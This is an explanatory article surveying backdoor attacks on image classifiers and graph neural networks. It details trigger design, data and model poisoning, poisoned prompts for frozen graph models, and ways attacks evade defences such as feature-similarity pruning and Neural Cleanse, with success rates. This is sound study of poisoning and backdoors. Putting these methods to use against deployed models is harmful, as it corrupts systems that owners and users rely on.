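# Backdoor attacks on graph neural networks, reinforcement learning agents and malware detectors

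## What is a backdoor attack, and what does the image case take for granted?

A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker picked in advance. Researchers first developed these attacks on image classifiers, where a trigger can be as simple as a patch of pixels in one corner. They have since applied them to graph neural networks, reinforcement learning agents and malware detectors, but most of the vocabulary, measurements and defences still come from work on images.

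### BadNets

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They used MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and stamped a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy. Then they changed the copies' labels, so that a stamped 1, say, was labelled a 5, and trained the network on the originals and the copies together. That corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so they would not trigger the backdoor. Across all 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another, the single-pixel version raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points over a network trained only on clean images. On stamped images, the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

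A single network can learn both to read digits and to detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues suggest imagining two networks side by side, one for each task, with a final layer that switches between them. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the victim has fixed the architecture. But an ordinary network has spare capacity, and training it on the altered data builds the trigger detector into its weights. In the MNIST networks, some first-layer filters responded to the trigger and apparently to nothing else.

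The same attack worked on photographs of US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and the attack relabelled stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. The three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of these stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The researchers then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck to it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

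People often confuse backdoor attacks with evasion attacks, which are better known and alter only the test input. An evasion attacker looks for a small change that fools the trained model, usually by querying it many times and optimising the change for one image. A backdoor attacker needs some control over training, but can then choose almost any trigger and apply it to any input with no further computation. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) concede in their survey, *Backdoor Learning*, that the line blurs for "universal" evasion attacks, where one perturbation fools a model on many images. They still distinguish the two by mechanism, since evasion exploits existing differences between how models and people classify, while a backdoor exploits a network's tendency to learn whatever link the training data contain.

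### Measuring a backdoor

Backdoors also differ from cruder poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training data just to make the model worse. The owner sees that damage as soon as they test the model, but the same test does not reveal a backdoor, so researchers report at least two numbers for every attack.

Suppose an attacker alters 50 of 1,000 training images. The poisoning rate is 5%. The test set holds 200 images, 20 of each digit, and the attacker's target class is 0. If the model gets 190 of the 200 unaltered images right, its clean accuracy is 95%. Now put the trigger on the 180 test images that are not zeros. If the model calls 162 of them zeros, the attack success rate is 162/180, or 90%. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write this as

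Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f is the trained model, T(x) the input with the trigger applied, y the true label and t the target class. The condition after the bar matters. A perfectly honest model would call the 20 real zeros zeros, and counting them would credit the attacker with a 10% success rate for nothing.

Poisoning rates from different papers are not always directly comparable, because some papers give them as a share of one class and others as a share of the whole training set. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, so 300 altered images make up 6% of a class but only 0.6% of the whole set. Gu and colleagues reported success on MNIST with backdoored images making up 10% of the training set, but an attacker can need far fewer. When Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, 75 of the 50,000 training images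 were enough.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images each from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothing. Crude poisoning, which gave 20% of the MNIST images random wrong labels, lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about seven points. A backdoor attack, which stamped a white 3 × 3 square on the same share of images and relabelled them, lowered it by a quarter of a point and had a success rate of 98.8%. Across both datasets, all three classifiers and poisoning rates from 5% to 20%, attack success never fell below 96.67% and often reached 100%. The random forest, the most accurate classifier on clean data, was also among the easiest to backdoor. These results show that simple models can be backdoored, but they are little evidence about harder cases,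 since none of the models is a deep network and the trigger is easy to see.

### Who can plant one

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. Li and colleagues describe three that recur throughout the literature and differ in what the victim gets from a third party.

| What the victim takes from outside | What the attacker can change | What the defender can still do |
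| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The data and their labels | Clean the data, control training, repair the model, filter inputs |
| A training service | The data and the training procedure, but not the architecture | Repair the returned model, filter inputs |
| A pre-trained model | Everything up to the finished model | Filter inputs; repair the model if the victim holds the file |

The attacker can do more and the defender can do less as you move from the top row to the bottom. An attack that needs only poisoned data is therefore possible in every row, and so is a defence that needs only the finished model.

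*BadNets* assumed the stronger attackers in the lower two rows. To test the pre-trained case, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user would. This network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network retrained the same way from a clean US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived retraining, but was much weaker. The attacker could strengthen it in advance by multiplying the weights that fed the trigger-sensitive neurons. A factor of 20 lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%.

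There is some evidence that people would download such a model. The same researchers looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public source of pre-trained networks, and found one model whose file did not match its published checksum. It had 49 stars and 24 comments, and no comment mentioned the mismatch. Of the practitioners questioned for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, and only 24.3% said they use none.

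### Poison with correct labels

The BadNets recipe has a weakness in the data-only setting, because the poisoned images carry wrong labels that a person who looks at them will notice. Turner and colleagues showed that a person can find some of these images by inspecting only a small part of the training set. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images.

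A clean-label attack avoids this by leaving every label correct. The naive version stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, and it hardly works. Even with a quarter of the class stamped, attack success passed 50% for just one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This is because the network can learn to label a picture of a bird as "bird" from the bird itself, without relying on the trigger.

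The remedy is to make the bird harder for the network to recognise, which Turner and colleagues did in two ways before applying the trigger. One used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other added a small perturbation designed to raise the error of a surrogate model, a separately trained classifier that stood in for the victim's. In both cases the images still looked correctly labelled to a person. With the perturbations, 75 poisoned images were enough for more than 50% attack success on half the classes. Throughout training, the network's error on the poisoned images stayed high whenever the researchers removed the trigger, which supports the explanation that the network had come to rely on it. Clean-label attacks remain less effective than attacks that change labels, as Li and colleagues note, but they suit an attacker who can contribute data but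 can't control how others label it.

### Looking for the trigger

Some image defences search the training data for poison. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues assume that a real speed-limit sign and a stamped stop sign get the same label for different reasons, and that the difference should be visible inside the network. They train a network on the suspect data, record the last hidden layer's activations for each training example, and split each class into two clusters. In a clean class, the clusters tend to be of similar size. In a poisoned class, the poison nearly always (over 99% of the time in their experiments) falls into a separate cluster, which the defender can discard. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) uses a related statistical trace in the network's internal representations. Removing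 the examples that showed it and retraining brought the error rate on triggered inputs to within 1% of a clean network's.

A defender who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a stamped image as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

where the mask m says which pixels to replace and Δ says what to put there. For every class in turn, their method searches for the smallest mask that would push images of all other classes into it. Turning any sign at all into a speed limit normally takes a large change. If a backdoor exists, a change no bigger than the trigger will do, so an abnormally small mask gives away both the backdoor and its target class. The search assumes that one trigger works on inputs from any class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, and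 its cost rises with the number of classes. An adaptive trigger, which the attacker generates afresh for each input, violates the further assumption that a single pattern is there to be found.

Other defenders skip the search and try to remove the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) first removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since the backdoor may be in them, and then fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on clean data. This cut the success rate of an untargeted traffic-sign attack from 99% to 29%, and from 90% to 37% when the attacker had planned for the pruning. Repairs of this kind need data the defender can trust. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024), for instance, assumes a clean set of about 1%.

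These results were weaker under a common test than in the original papers. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that nearly three quarters had tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They then ran more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one defence, Metasift, both stopped the attacks and kept the model useful. The others left the backdoor working, ruined accuracy on clean images or failed to finish. Spectral signatures often preserved accuracy without removing the backdoor, and Narcissus, a clean-label attack, got past Neural Cleanse and two other detectors. The reviewers used each defence's default settings, which probably understates what careful tuning could achieve. Still, even for image classifiers, which researchers have studied most, defenders cannot yet rely on any one method to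 work everywhere.

### Four assumptions, and three systems that break them

All of this takes four things for granted, and each of them fails in at least one of the systems that follow.

An image is a fixed grid, so a trigger can occupy the same position in every picture, such as the bottom right corner. The mask in Neural Cleanse depends on this. The assumption can be fragile even for images. When Turner and colleagues trained with random flips and crops, a trigger in one corner became almost useless, and they had to repeat it in all four.

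The attacker can also change any pixel without changing what the image shows. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, and the file is still a valid image whatever colours its pixels have.

The image case also takes for granted what counts as success. A classifier makes one decision per input, and each decision is right or wrong on its own, so the attack success rate is a simple proportion.

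Finally, the basic attack requires the attacker to control the labels or the training. *BadNets* assumed an attacker who could change the training procedure in any way. Clean-label attacks relax this requirement.

A graph neural network (GNN) has no grid. Its input is a set of nodes joined by edges, for example papers joined by citations or atoms joined by bonds, and each node starts with a list of numbers that describe it. The network computes by message passing. In each layer every node collects its neighbours' lists, averages or sums them, and combines the result with its own list through learned weights. One common form is

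h_v ← φ( A·h_v + B·mean of h_u over the neighbours u of v ),

where h_v is the list for node v, A and B are learned matrices and φ is a simple non-linear function. After two layers a node's list depends on everything within two steps of it. The network can then label single nodes, such as a paper's subject, or pool all the lists to label the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Neighbours come in no particular order and a graph has no corner, so an attacker must decide what a trigger is even made of.

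An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes many decisions, and each one affects what it faces next. At every step it observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, usually a neural network. One complete run, such as a game, is an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody labels the correct action at each step, so the agent has to learn it from the rewards. One bad move may not affect the result, but several in a row may lose the game, so the number of wrong decisions is a poor measure of harm. If the agent plays against an opponent, its observations include the opponent's actions.

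Like an image classifier, a malware detector makes a single decision about each input, malicious or benign, but its attacker lacks the other freedoms of the image case. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, distinguish dynamic analysis, which observes a program running in a sealed environment, from static analysis, which examines the file without running it. Many commercial products use static analysis to block a file before it runs. Software extracts a list of numbers from the file and its metadata, and the classifier receives only that list. Researchers call the list the feature space and the real file the problem space. To get a certain value into the list, an attacker has to edit the program in a way that leaves it able to run. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files and get many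 of them from services to which anyone, including attackers, can submit, but the labels come from a pool of independent antivirus engines. The companies also tend to train in-house or keep control of the training software, so an attacker can do little more than submit files. Severi and colleagues therefore argue that the BadNets threat model is hard to apply here.

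## What serves as a trigger in a graph, and who can plant it?

A graph has no fixed positions where an attacker could place a trigger, and graphs in the same dataset can differ greatly in size. The attacker therefore has to build the trigger from nodes' connections and features, and make it recognisable wherever it appears in the graph.

Two research groups described backdoor attacks on GNNs in June 2020, and each called its attack the first. Both groups mainly attacked models that classify whole graphs. One group poisoned the training data, and the other gave the victim a model that already contained the backdoor.

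### A random subgraph in the training data

*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses a small pattern of connections as the trigger. To insert it, the attacker picks some of a graph's nodes at random and replaces the edges among them with the pattern. The graph gains no nodes, and the chosen nodes keep their edges to the rest of the graph. The attacker does this to a few training graphs, changes their labels to the target class, and later inserts the same pattern into any graph they want the model to misclassify.

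Four parameters describe the attack. The first two are the number of nodes in the trigger, t, and its density,

ρ = 2e / (t(t − 1)),

where e is the number of edges, so that ρ is the share of node pairs that are connected. The others are the poisoning rate and the method for drawing the pattern. By default Zhang and colleagues use the Erdős–Rényi method, which goes through the pairs one by one and connects each with probability ρ.

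One of their datasets comes from Twitter. Each graph represents one user, with the accounts that follow or are followed by that user and the links among them all, and the GNN has to decide whether the user is fake or genuine. The graphs average 63 nodes, so a trigger a fifth of that size has about 13. Thirteen nodes form 78 pairs, so a trigger with a density of 0.8 has about 62 edges, compared with about 41 for 13 nodes picked from an average Twitter graph. The attacker poisons 5% of the 987 training graphs, or about 49, and labels them "genuine".

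The resulting model classified 82% of the fake test users as genuine when their graphs contained the trigger. Its accuracy on clean graphs was 69%, compared with 71% for a model trained on clean data. To see how much of the success came from the backdoor, Zhang and colleagues also tested a clean model on graphs with the trigger and the backdoored model on graphs without it. The table shows the share of test graphs from other classes that each model put in the target class. Bitcoin is a set of transaction graphs labelled licit or illicit, and COLLAB is a set of physicists' collaboration networks.

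| | Twitter | Bitcoin | COLLAB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean model, no trigger | 19% | 40% | 25% |
| Clean model, trigger | 24% | 51% | 52% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 82% | 78% | 75% |

The three attacks differ in strength, though they look about equal in the bottom row. On COLLAB, the rewiring alone makes a clean model predict the target class about half the time, because it damages the graph and the model's mistakes lean towards that class, which has the most training examples. Poisoning the data adds 23 percentage points on COLLAB and 58 on Twitter. The Bitcoin graphs average fewer than 12 nodes, so the trigger there has only three, which can hardly form a distinctive pattern.

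Distinctiveness also explains why the crude Erdős–Rényi method works best. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two methods that imitate real networks: the small-world model, which starts from a ring of neighbours and rewires some of the links, and preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to join well-connected ones. Both had lower success rates, probably because clean graphs already contain patches that look like these triggers, which makes the GNN harder to train to associate them with the target class. In a second experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers thinned out the Twitter graphs to various densities while holding the trigger's density at 0.3. Success generally fell as the graphs became denser, but it also dipped when the graph and trigger had the same density.

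It is less clear what the network learns to recognise. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger for every poisoned graph and every test graph, the attack's success rate on Twitter was 81%, against 82% with one fixed trigger. They suspect that the random triggers resemble each other and may even be identical in shape. But for 13 nodes at density 0.8, the chance that two independent draws have the same shape is below one in a thousand. The network has more plausibly learned a general property, such as an unusually dense patch of random wiring. If so, there may be no single subgraph for a defender to find.

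The choice of nodes also matters, at least on Twitter. The success rate there fell from 82% to 68% when the attacker rewired the best-connected nodes, to 55% with the least connected and to 28% with a group that was already densely linked. That last figure is no higher than the backdoored model's rate without any trigger, probably because a dense trigger changes little in a group that is already dense. On the other two datasets, the choice made little difference.

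Anyone who can contribute labelled graphs to a training set could carry out this attack, for instance through accounts on a service that collects data from its users. The attacker must set the labels, as in BadNets, but doesn't need to know the victim's architecture. On Twitter, the attack had success rates between 81% and 84% against three different GNNs. A certified defence tested in the same study helped against small triggers but not large ones.

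### A backdoor in a pre-trained encoder

In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) study a different supply chain, in which the attacker publishes a pre-trained GNN. Labelled graphs are scarce in fields such as drug discovery, so users download such a model to turn each graph into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. They then add a small classifier and fine-tune the combined model. The attacker has a small sample of data from the user's task but does not know which classifier the user will add or how the model will be fine-tuned.

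The attack, called GTA (for "graph trojaning attack"), therefore aims at the embeddings and ignores the final answer. It uses two losses:

ℓ_atk = average distance between f(G with trigger) and f(G′)

ℓ_ret = average distance between f(G) and f₀(G).

Here f is the backdoored encoder and f₀ the original one. In ℓ_atk, G comes from the other classes and G′ from the target class. When ℓ_atk is small, f maps triggered graphs close to graphs of the target class, so almost any simple classifier will treat the two alike. When ℓ_ret is small, f maps clean graphs close to where f₀ maps them.

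The best trigger depends on the encoder's weights, and the weights have to suit the trigger. Xi and colleagues write this as a two-level problem: find the trigger that minimises ℓ_atk, given weights that minimise ℓ_ret for that trigger. An exact solution would require retraining the encoder after every small change to the trigger, so they alternate between one or more gradient steps on the weights, with the trigger fixed, and a step on the trigger, calculated as if the weights had already moved one step further. About every 20 rounds, they retrain the encoder properly. The trigger does not appear in ℓ_ret as printed, and minimising that loss alone would simply give back the original encoder. However, the text describes an encoder "thoroughly trained based on the current trigger", so the working procedure presumably includes triggered graphs.

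Attacks differ in where they place the trigger. Zhang and colleagues rewired random nodes. GTA replaces the subgraph that has as many nodes as the trigger and needs the fewest edge changes to match it. Finding even an exact copy of a pattern inside a larger graph is NP-hard, so GTA builds up a match one node at a time and drops any partial match that is already worse than the best match found so far.

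GTA also makes an adaptive trigger, a new one for each graph. A small attention network first encodes every node i of the subgraph due for replacement as a vector z_i, which reflects the node's features and its surroundings. Two learned functions then turn these vectors into the trigger. One connects nodes i and j if

cos(W z_i, W z_j) ≥ ½,

and the other gives node i the new features σ(V z_i + b), where W, V and b are learned and σ is a non-linear function. So the trigger consists of both edges and features. There is a circularity in this, since the choice of subgraph depends on the trigger and the trigger depends on the subgraph. The method starts from a random subgraph and updates the two in turn.

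To measure the benefit of adapting the trigger to each graph, Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two simpler versions that use one trigger for all graphs. In one test, they pre-trained the encoder on molecules from the AIDS dataset and fine-tuned it to classify molecules from the Toxicant dataset. The attacker had 1% of the Toxicant data, about 100 molecules. A fully connected trigger with the same features on every node succeeded 80.2% of the time, a fixed trigger with optimised edges and features 85.5%, and the adaptive trigger 99.8%. GTA's lowest success rate across this set of tests was 91.4%, in a case where the attacker had the least data and clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

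The attack also worked on a public encoder that others had pre-trained on 456,000 molecules. With 1% of the user's data, it succeeded 99.0% of the time on AIDS and 96.4% on Toxicant. With 0.2%, which for AIDS is about four molecules, the rates were 94.4% and 92.5%. Replacing the user's neural classifier with naive Bayes, a random forest or gradient boosting left success on Toxicant between 90.1% and 99.5%. A simpler encoder would not help much either. In one test, going from three layers to one reduced the attack's success from 99.1% to 95.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by three points.

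GTA did less well against models that classify single nodes within one large graph, even though the attacker had access to the full classifier. In this setting, the attacker aims to change the label of every unlabelled node close enough to the trigger for message passing to reach it. GTA's success rate was 89.7% on a Bitcoin transaction network and 69.1% on a network of Facebook pages. Xi and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the Facebook features, which are all zeros and ones and leave less room for adjustment. The fixed triggers did worse on Facebook, at 42.6% and 59.6%.

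All of these tests let the attacker edit the graph directly, but in practice the graph is often computed from something else, which the attacker has to change instead. Xi and colleagues tried this with Android apps, which a detector converts into graphs of their function calls. To keep each app's behaviour the same, they only added calls that do nothing and raised the counts of certain instructions. They then converted the altered graphs back into apps and checked that the apps still ran on a device. The attack succeeded 94.3% of the time when they changed only the connections and 96.2% when they also changed features, compared with 97.2% and 100% when they could edit the graph freely.

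That is a small loss, but the dataset had only 211 apps. The researchers also concede that someone who decompiles an app might find and remove the idle calls. Other inputs are harder to edit. It's difficult to alter a fingerprint at will, or to check that a molecule with the desired graph can exist. On a social network, an attacker with a handful of accounts controls only a small part of the graph, and the rest keeps changing.

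### The same trigger with less control

GTA's success rates depend heavily on the attacker controlling the encoder. In *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022) tested GTA with an attacker who could only poison 5% of the training graphs, including their labels. They built GTA's triggers with a surrogate model, then trained fresh GNNs on the poisoned data. On WinMal, a set of call graphs from Windows programs, GTA had reached a 100% success rate in the original experiments, with an architecture called GraphSAGE. With poisoned data alone, it reached 16% on GraphSAGE and 12% on a graph convolutional network (GCN), the most common type of GNN. The generator had fitted its triggers to one particular model, so a newly trained one was unlikely to respond to them.

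Yang and colleagues' own attack, TRAP, drops the idea of a subgraph. Its trigger is a handful of edges, five in their main experiments, which the attacker adds or deletes wherever they matter most. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN on clean data and computes how the loss for the target class would respond to a change in each possible edge. Each pair of nodes then gets the score

S(u, v) = g_uv · (2a_uv − 1),

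where g_uv is the gradient and a_uv is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The second factor makes the sign come out right, since the only possible change to an existing edge is to delete it and the only possible change to a missing one is to add it. The attacker makes the five changes with the highest scores.

On WinMal, TRAP succeeded 76% of the time against a GCN and 61% against GraphSAGE. Zhang and colleagues' random subgraph succeeded 49% of the time against the GCN, but it had only five nodes in graphs that average 782, far below the 20% they used. GTA did slightly better than TRAP on some combinations of dataset and model when the victim's network had wider layers than the surrogate. A success rate for a graph trigger means little without a statement of what the attacker controlled.

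### Choosing the place with an explanation tool

Randomly chosen nodes may fall in a part of the graph that decides its label, and a defender could notice the change there. Searching for a similar subgraph avoids this but takes a lot of computation. In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) tried to choose nodes with less computation by using GNNExplainer, a tool that finds which nodes and features contributed most to a GNN's prediction. They ran it on a clean model, ranked the nodes of each graph by importance, and placed a random subgraph on the most important nodes, the least important ones or a random selection.

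Placing the trigger on the least important nodes worked about as well as placing it on random ones, and both generally beat using the most important nodes. All three choices gave over 93% success on the GIN architecture, but at most 82% on GraphSAGE. Xu and colleagues suggest that overwriting the important nodes destroys what the network needs to tell the classes apart, so it uses capacity to relearn that and has less left for the trigger. The explanation tool therefore adds little to the success rate, but it helps the attacker avoid the parts of a graph that a suspicious defender would examine first.

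The same researchers also built a trigger made only of features, to attack models that classify single nodes. In the Cora dataset, each node is a scientific paper, linked to others by citations, and its features record which of 1,433 words it contains. The attacker sets a tenth of these entries to 1, or about 143 words, which is not a subtle change, and relabels the node. When the researchers used GraphLIME, a second explanation tool, to choose the entries, the attack succeeded more than 84% of the time and clean accuracy fell by less than 2.5 points.

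Xu, Abad and Picek (2023), in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, halved the trigger to 5% of the features and compared placing it on the most and least important features in two citation networks. The attack generally worked better with the least important features, sometimes by a wide margin. Xu and colleagues then ran GNNExplainer to check whether the backdoored models relied on the features that carried the trigger. The overlap was usually high when the attack succeeded and much lower when it failed. In one case the attack failed despite high overlap. The trigger was on the most important features, and the model still recognised the original pattern alongside it.

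A feature trigger can also be harder to notice than a block of ones. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, leave the graph's edges untouched and shift the features of randomly chosen nodes, keeping every value within the feature's normal range and type. They report more than 94% success even against randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the input.

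### Poisoned prompts

Attackers can also plant backdoors in recent graph models that users adapt with prompts. The user keeps the weights of a large pre-trained model frozen and learns a prompt from a few labelled examples. The prompt is usually a short list of numbers, p, which the model adds to the features of every node, so that it computes f(A, X + p) from the connections A and the features X. An attacker can poison the pre-trained encoder, as CrossBA does, or only the prompt, as the later TGPA does.

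Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, consider an attacker who publishes a poisoned prompt for a model that uses both text and connections. Each node is a document whose text a language model converts into features, so the attacker loses the direct control over features that GTA relied on. Their attack, DTGBA, uses two triggers at once. A large language model lightly rewrites the target document so that it leans towards the target class, and a learned generator attaches up to three other nodes to the document through a single link. The text in these nodes comes from the existing graph, so it doesn't look artificial.

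Xue and colleagues tested this on GraphCLIP, a public model of this kind, with five labelled examples per class. On Cora, the attack succeeded 94.4% of the time with three attached nodes and 84.4% with one. Clean accuracy was about 69% either way, close to the 70.7% of a prompt without a backdoor. GTA's trigger reached 71.0% success and lowered clean accuracy to 56.8%, but they had to run it without its feature optimisation, so the comparison reflects GTA's dependence on features more than its effectiveness. The attached nodes also accounted for most of DTGBA's success, since rewriting the text improved success on Cora by only about 2%.

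The attacker in this scenario knows a lot, including the labelled examples used for tuning and the texts that the model will later classify. Xue and colleagues relaxed this assumption by tuning the prompt on one citation network and attacking another with the same set of labels, and the attack still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time on the unseen network. Further tuning of the prompt by a user on clean examples weakens the backdoor more. With ten examples per class, the success rate on Cora fell from 92.9% to 55.7%. A hardened version, which the attacker trains with random noise added to the prompt, kept a success rate of up to 72.8%.

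An attacker who can only poison data also does not know how the victim will train. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) tested GTA and two later attacks on PubMed, a citation network with three classes, using triggers designed on an ordinary supervised GNN. The attacks had success rates between 88% and 93% when the victim also used supervised training but with another common architecture. When the victim adapted a frozen model with a prompt, the success rates dropped to between 20% and 38%, which is roughly what random guessing among three classes would give, or less.

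Their remedy, CP-GBA, starts from real subgraphs around nodes of the target class. It groups them by similarity, keeps a small set of typical ones and refines these using a frozen encoder, while also training a prompt and a classifier. To poison a node, the attacker attaches the most similar stored trigger. On four datasets, the attack succeeded 92% to 96% of the time, averaged over victim models that used supervised training, prompts or contrastive learning (which trains an encoder without labels by comparing altered copies of a graph). The best earlier attack averaged 63% to 73%.

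Some of these victim models were poor classifiers even without a backdoor. The clean prompted model on PubMed was right only 43% of the time, and a backdoor in a model that weak would matter little. Liu and Li motivate their threat model with an attacker who creates fake accounts on a social network and waits for others to collect the data, but their attacker also assigns the target label to every poisoned node. Someone who only runs the accounts would often have no say in how the collector labels them.

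## How is a trigger hidden when the target is one node in a large network?

An attacker who runs a few fake accounts on a social network can link them to other users but can't change those users' profiles or friendships. Many attacks on node classification, where a GNN labels single nodes in one large graph (for instance, to decide which users are malicious), assume this kind of attacker. The trigger is a small group of new nodes that the attacker links to a target, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

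Such a trigger reaches the target only through message passing, where it competes with all the target's other neighbours. Suppose a GNN describes each node with one number, positive for "genuine" and negative for "malicious", and averages each node with its neighbours. The target scores −1, and so do its d neighbours. The attacker adds one trigger node that scores +10. The average becomes

(10 − (d + 1)) / (d + 2).

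With two neighbours this is 7/4, or 1.75, and the target passes as genuine. With 20 neighbours it is −11/22, or −0.5, and the attack fails. The average falls to zero at nine neighbours. Well-connected nodes therefore resist a trigger that would flip a node with few links. The attacker can attach more trigger nodes or make the existing one more extreme (a score of +100 would lift the 20-neighbour average to about 3.6), but either change makes the attack easier to notice.

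### Two weaknesses in the early attacks

In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how noticeable the first graph attacks were. They used OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers in 40 subject classes, and limited each trigger to three nodes. Their attacker sees the training data but doesn't know the victim's architecture, and later attacks nodes that were not in the training graph, such as users who joined afterwards. The attacker also sets the labels of the poisoned nodes, which they argue is plausible where a platform collects its labels from users' reports.

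The first weakness was how much poison the attacks needed. With 80 poisoned nodes, two versions of the random subgraph attack succeeded 0.06% and 0.08% of the time, and GTA, which generates a trigger for each target, succeeded 37.4% of the time. GTA reached 94.8% only with 2,400 poisoned nodes. With three trigger nodes for each poisoned node, that requires 7,200 fake papers and 2,400 false labels.

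The second weakness comes from homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to resemble each other. A paper on databases mostly cites other papers on databases, so the two ends of a genuine edge usually have similar features. The early attacks did not make a trigger resemble the node it joined. Dai and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the features at the two ends of every edge and removed the least similar tenth of the edges. GTA's success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.4%. When they also discarded the labels of the nodes on those edges, it fell to 0.04%. On a clean graph, pruning modestly lowered the model's accuracy, from 65.5% to 62.2%.

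### Choosing the nodes and matching the neighbours

Their own attack, UGBA (for "unnoticeable graph backdoor attack"), reduces the amount of poison by choosing carefully where to put it. If a trigger works on a typical node, it should work on the many nodes like it, whereas random selection may spend several triggers on near-duplicates. The attacker trains a GCN on the clean graph, takes the list of numbers h_v that it computes for each node, and sorts the nodes of every class except the target class into clusters. Each node then gets the score

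m(v) = ‖h_v − c‖ + λ · deg(v),

where c is the centre of the node's cluster, deg(v) is its number of neighbours and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours typical nodes. The second penalises hubs, because a false label on a hub also misleads the model about its many neighbours, and the owner might notice the loss of accuracy. Dai and colleagues write that they take the nodes with the highest scores, but those would be the least typical and best connected, so they presumably mean the lowest.

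A small neural network then generates the trigger. It reads the target's features and produces features for the new nodes and the edges among them. To get past pruning, its training includes the penalty

L_c = sum of max(0, T − cos(x_j, x_k)) over the trigger's edges,

where x_j and x_k are the features at the two ends of an edge. The sum covers the edges inside the trigger and the one that joins it to the target. An edge with a similarity of at least T costs nothing, and any other edge costs the amount by which it falls short.

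The generator also has to work on a model that the attacker has never seen. UGBA handles this with a two-level optimisation similar to GTA's, except that the model inside it is now only a surrogate:

minimise L_g + β L_c over the generator's weights,

given surrogate weights that minimise L_s.

L_s is the surrogate's error on the training data, including the poison. L_g measures how far the surrogate is from giving the target label when every node in the graph carries a trigger, and β sets the weight of the similarity penalty. The method alternates between the two levels, as GTA does, and takes five steps on the surrogate for each step on the generator. The trained generator needs about two milliseconds for each new target.

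The table shows success rates averaged over three victim architectures: a GCN, GraphSAGE and a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Flickr is a network of 89,250 images in which images that share properties, such as location, are linked.

| Dataset (poisoned nodes) | GTA | GTA, pruned | UGBA | UGBA, pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora (10) | 90.3% | 17.6% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
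| PubMed (40) | 86.6% | 28.1% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Flickr (80) | 88.6% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 90.3% |
| OGB-arxiv (160) | 75.0% | 0.01% | 96.6% | 93.1% |

UGBA still succeeded at least 91% of the time when the defender also discarded suspicious labels. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points on OGB-arxiv and by at most 0.3 points elsewhere. On OGB-arxiv, two trigger nodes achieved a success rate of 98.9% before pruning, and one node achieved 83.0%. The averages include one unstable case, the attention network on Flickr, where pruning cut UGBA's success to 72.2%, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points over five runs.

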